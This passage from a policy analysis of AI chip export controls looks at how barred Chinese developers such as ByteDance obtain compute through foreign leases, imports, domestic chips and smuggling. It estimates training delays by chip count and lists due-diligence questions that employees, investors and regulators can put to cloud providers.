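- **Other landlords.** Aolani Cloud has leased it H100s in Malaysia since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Besides the planned 36,000 B200s there, ByteDance was considering over 7,000 more in Indonesia.
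- **Legal purchases.** In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports. Approval didn't guarantee delivery, since Beijing reportedly stopped H200s at the border. BIS also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.
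- **Chinese chips.** ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX, according to Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*. They are for running finished models, which could free Nvidia chips for training.

Smuggling is possible too. A Shanghai company used Blackwell hardware, including a rack of 72 chips, as security for a 96 million yuan bank loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. About 35 such racks would replace 5,000 H100s. According to RCR Wireless, Bloomberg's sources doubted in 2025 that smugglers could move more than 100,000 advanced chips, but 35 racks hold only about 2,500.

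A young start-up has fewer options. Here is how long it would need to train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the chips it could find without the data centre:

| H100s available elsewhere | Time to train | Delay compared with 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Can't train it | Indefinite |
| 757 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 1,250 | 7 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 2,500 | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5,000 or more | 8 weeks | None |

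(The earlier formula for months saved gives longer delays because it assumes that every run lasts equally long. A developer with fewer chips can choose to wait.)

If we treat a three-month delay as material, the verdict depends on whether the renter can get about 1,900 chips elsewhere. With fewer, it loses more than three months. The delay is also no longer than the wait for a similar cluster, so a renter that finds one after six weeks loses at most six weeks.

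The November 2026 rule could make the data centre more important. Before the rule, the renter could look for another 5,000 chips in Malaysia or Japan. Since then, providers there have needed a licence for more than 757 chips. If they obey the rule and the data centre ignores it, the data centre could save the renter ten months.

The renter might also use few of the chips for training. ByteDance wanted its Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers outside China, according to The Decoder. If the renter used 4,000 of the 5,000 chips to run finished models, the other 1,000 would take over nine months to train V4-Pro, only about three months less than 757 chips would take.

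The most useful check is to trace the customer to its ultimate parent, as long as the data centre then refuses the customer or applies for a licence. The 5,000 H100s total about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold, so an existing service needs a licence by 17 February 2027. If BIS grants the licence, the rental continues legally and has the same effect on training as before.

A young provider could lose a lot of business by refusing to rent to a barred developer. Morales reports that a deal with ByteDance helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. Renting to a barred developer may therefore also help a provider grow large enough to supply frontier AI developers.

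### Questions for a real provider

The inputs that matter most in these examples rarely appear in annual reports or price lists, but employees, investors and regulators can each get some of them.

An employee can often see how the company treats customers in practice:

- **What is the largest group of connected chips that one customer has, and how long will it keep them?** If the answer is 64 chips for a week, the provider can matter only for further training. With 5,000 for a year, ask who the customer is.
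- **Who uses the chips when the customer is a reseller or another cloud company?** "We don't know" means that nobody can finish the assessment.
- **When did we last refuse a customer because of what it wanted to do?** A provider that has never refused anyone may have had only harmless customers, or its checks may be a formality.
- **Who can suspend a large customer on a Saturday night?** A customer with 10,000 H100s uses 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

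An investor can ask about revenue and plans before putting in money:

- **Who are the ultimate parents of the largest customers?** Nscale's filings show why the name on the contract isn't enough. Katten warns that the November 2026 rule may affect companies that finance data centres as well as those that run them.
- **How much of next year's revenue needs a BIS licence, and what happens if BIS refuses?** A provider with one barred customer and large debts may be tempted to carry on.
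- **Who would have bought these chips if the company hadn't?** If Microsoft was next in the queue, the order probably added few chips. Ask too whether the company will keep ordering every year and whether it developed its own electricity supply.
- **What share of the chips was rented in each of the last 12 months, and does the figure count idle machines that a customer has paid for?** For a marketplace, also ask what owners achieved before they joined.

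A regulator can compare companies and demand documents:

- **Does the same customer, or another company with the same parent, rent from other providers?** Three rentals of 700 H100s look small separately, but together they could train a model like V4-Pro in just over four months.
- **What could the customer have used instead?** Ask for the offers it turned down and the delivery dates it was quoted. Without these, estimates of time gained are mostly guesses.
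- **How would the provider notice if the use changed after the chips arrived?** National Law Review advises suppliers to keep checking for this after delivery.
- **Can the provider show that it acted on a warning?** Ask for the date when the warning appeared, the date when somebody looked into it, and how much computing the customer used in between.
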